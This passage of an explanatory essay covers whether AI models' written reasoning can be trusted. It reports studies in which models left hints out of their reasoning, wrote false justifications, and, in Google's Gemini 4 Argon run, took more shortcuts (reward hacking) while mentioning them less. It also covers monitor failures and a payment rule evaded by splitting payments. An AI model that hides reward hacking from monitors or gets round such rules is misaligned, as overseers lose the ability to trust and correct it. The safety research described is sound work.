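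How much the text leaves out depends partly on the problem. *predicting when rl training breaks chain of thought* observes that language models tend to write out all the critical steps when they solve difficult problems. If a calculation is too long for one pass through the layers, the model needs the text to store intermediate results. On an easy problem, it may not need to write anything.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentioned hints in test questions when those hints had changed the models' answers. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false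 justifications.

These figures may make the reasoning look worse than it was. Exame also describes research by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showing that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures. The figures also come from two models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

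### What a penalty did to one model's reasoning

Training can make the problem worse, even by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

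Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The silent ones would have increased from 112 to about 459. Someone who judged the model by its words alone would have thought the penalty was working.

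The run was small and wasn't part of any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the silence in the first run. It could lower the score for a sentence admitting a shortcut without removing the shortcut's advantage, so the model could improve its score by dropping the sentence.

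Deleting the word "district" from a language model's reasoning may leave the district's effect on the answer intact. Editing a decision tree doesn't create this problem, because once a bank deletes the question about districts, the tree no longer uses the district as an input.

Google now avoids training directly against its monitors and counts monitoring of written reasoning among its most effective safety techniques, according to passages from its report that thezvi reproduces in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Other developers have had similar accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such mistakes can spread, because developers may use one model's reasoning to train the next.

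### Whether written reasoning will stay useful

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models grow more capable. The paper examines how well models can solve problems without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but both suggest that monitoring will get harder as models grow more capable.

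More text doesn't always help the monitor either. Exame reports a security simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute used one OpenAI model to look for violations by another. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the other model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain why or state how many cases the comparison included, so the result may be peculiar to this test. In other experiments, the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone didn't. A plausible explanation may still mislead an AI monitor, much as the apartment formula distracted people from a strange apartment.

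Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its own output. The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

If a model approves half of all applicants, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each decision. Reasoning that always reveals the decision provides the full bit of information, while reasoning that fits both outcomes equally well provides none. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, including training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three.

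This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict what a model will do, but it is less useful for finding out why. If a model writes "refuse, because her savings are low" before every refusal, its reasoning predicts the decisions perfectly, even if the real cause is the applicant's district. Written reasoning is therefore worth reading as evidence, but it doesn't meet the standard that a tree meets.

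### Limiting what a black box may decide

If a large network can't be a white box, people can still control which decisions it makes, as Michie and Johnston proposed. Two considerations are how important the decision is and whether someone can check the output before it does harm.

Some outputs are much easier to check than to produce. A few lines of code can confirm that a network has put a list in order and kept all the numbers, so nobody has to trust the network. A bank could similarly use a language model to find an applicant's monthly savings in her bank statements and mark the page where each figure appears. A clerk can check the figures, and a small decision tree can then decide on the application.

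The bank would also have to limit what the model may report. If the model reads an employer's letter and reports "unstable employment", that judgement could settle the case before the tree applies its first test. The network would then in effect be making the decision, even though the tree would still be readable. It is safer to let the model report only facts that someone can check against a document, such as the date a contract ends.

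A company can put readable rules around the network in a system that acts on its own. An AI agent might prepare payments freely, while a fixed rule holds back any payment above $10,000 until a person approves it. Nobody has to understand the agent to know what this rule will do. But the rule covers only the cases its author thought of. Twenty payments of $9,000 would all go through, for a total of $180,000, unless another rule limits the daily total.

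These restrictions can rule out useful networks. A network may detect a disease from patterns in a scan that no doctor can see, so nobody can check its answer against the image. A hospital that allows only checkable outputs could not use this network, even if a controlled trial showed that it saves lives. For a network like this, London's advice to rely on testing seems better.
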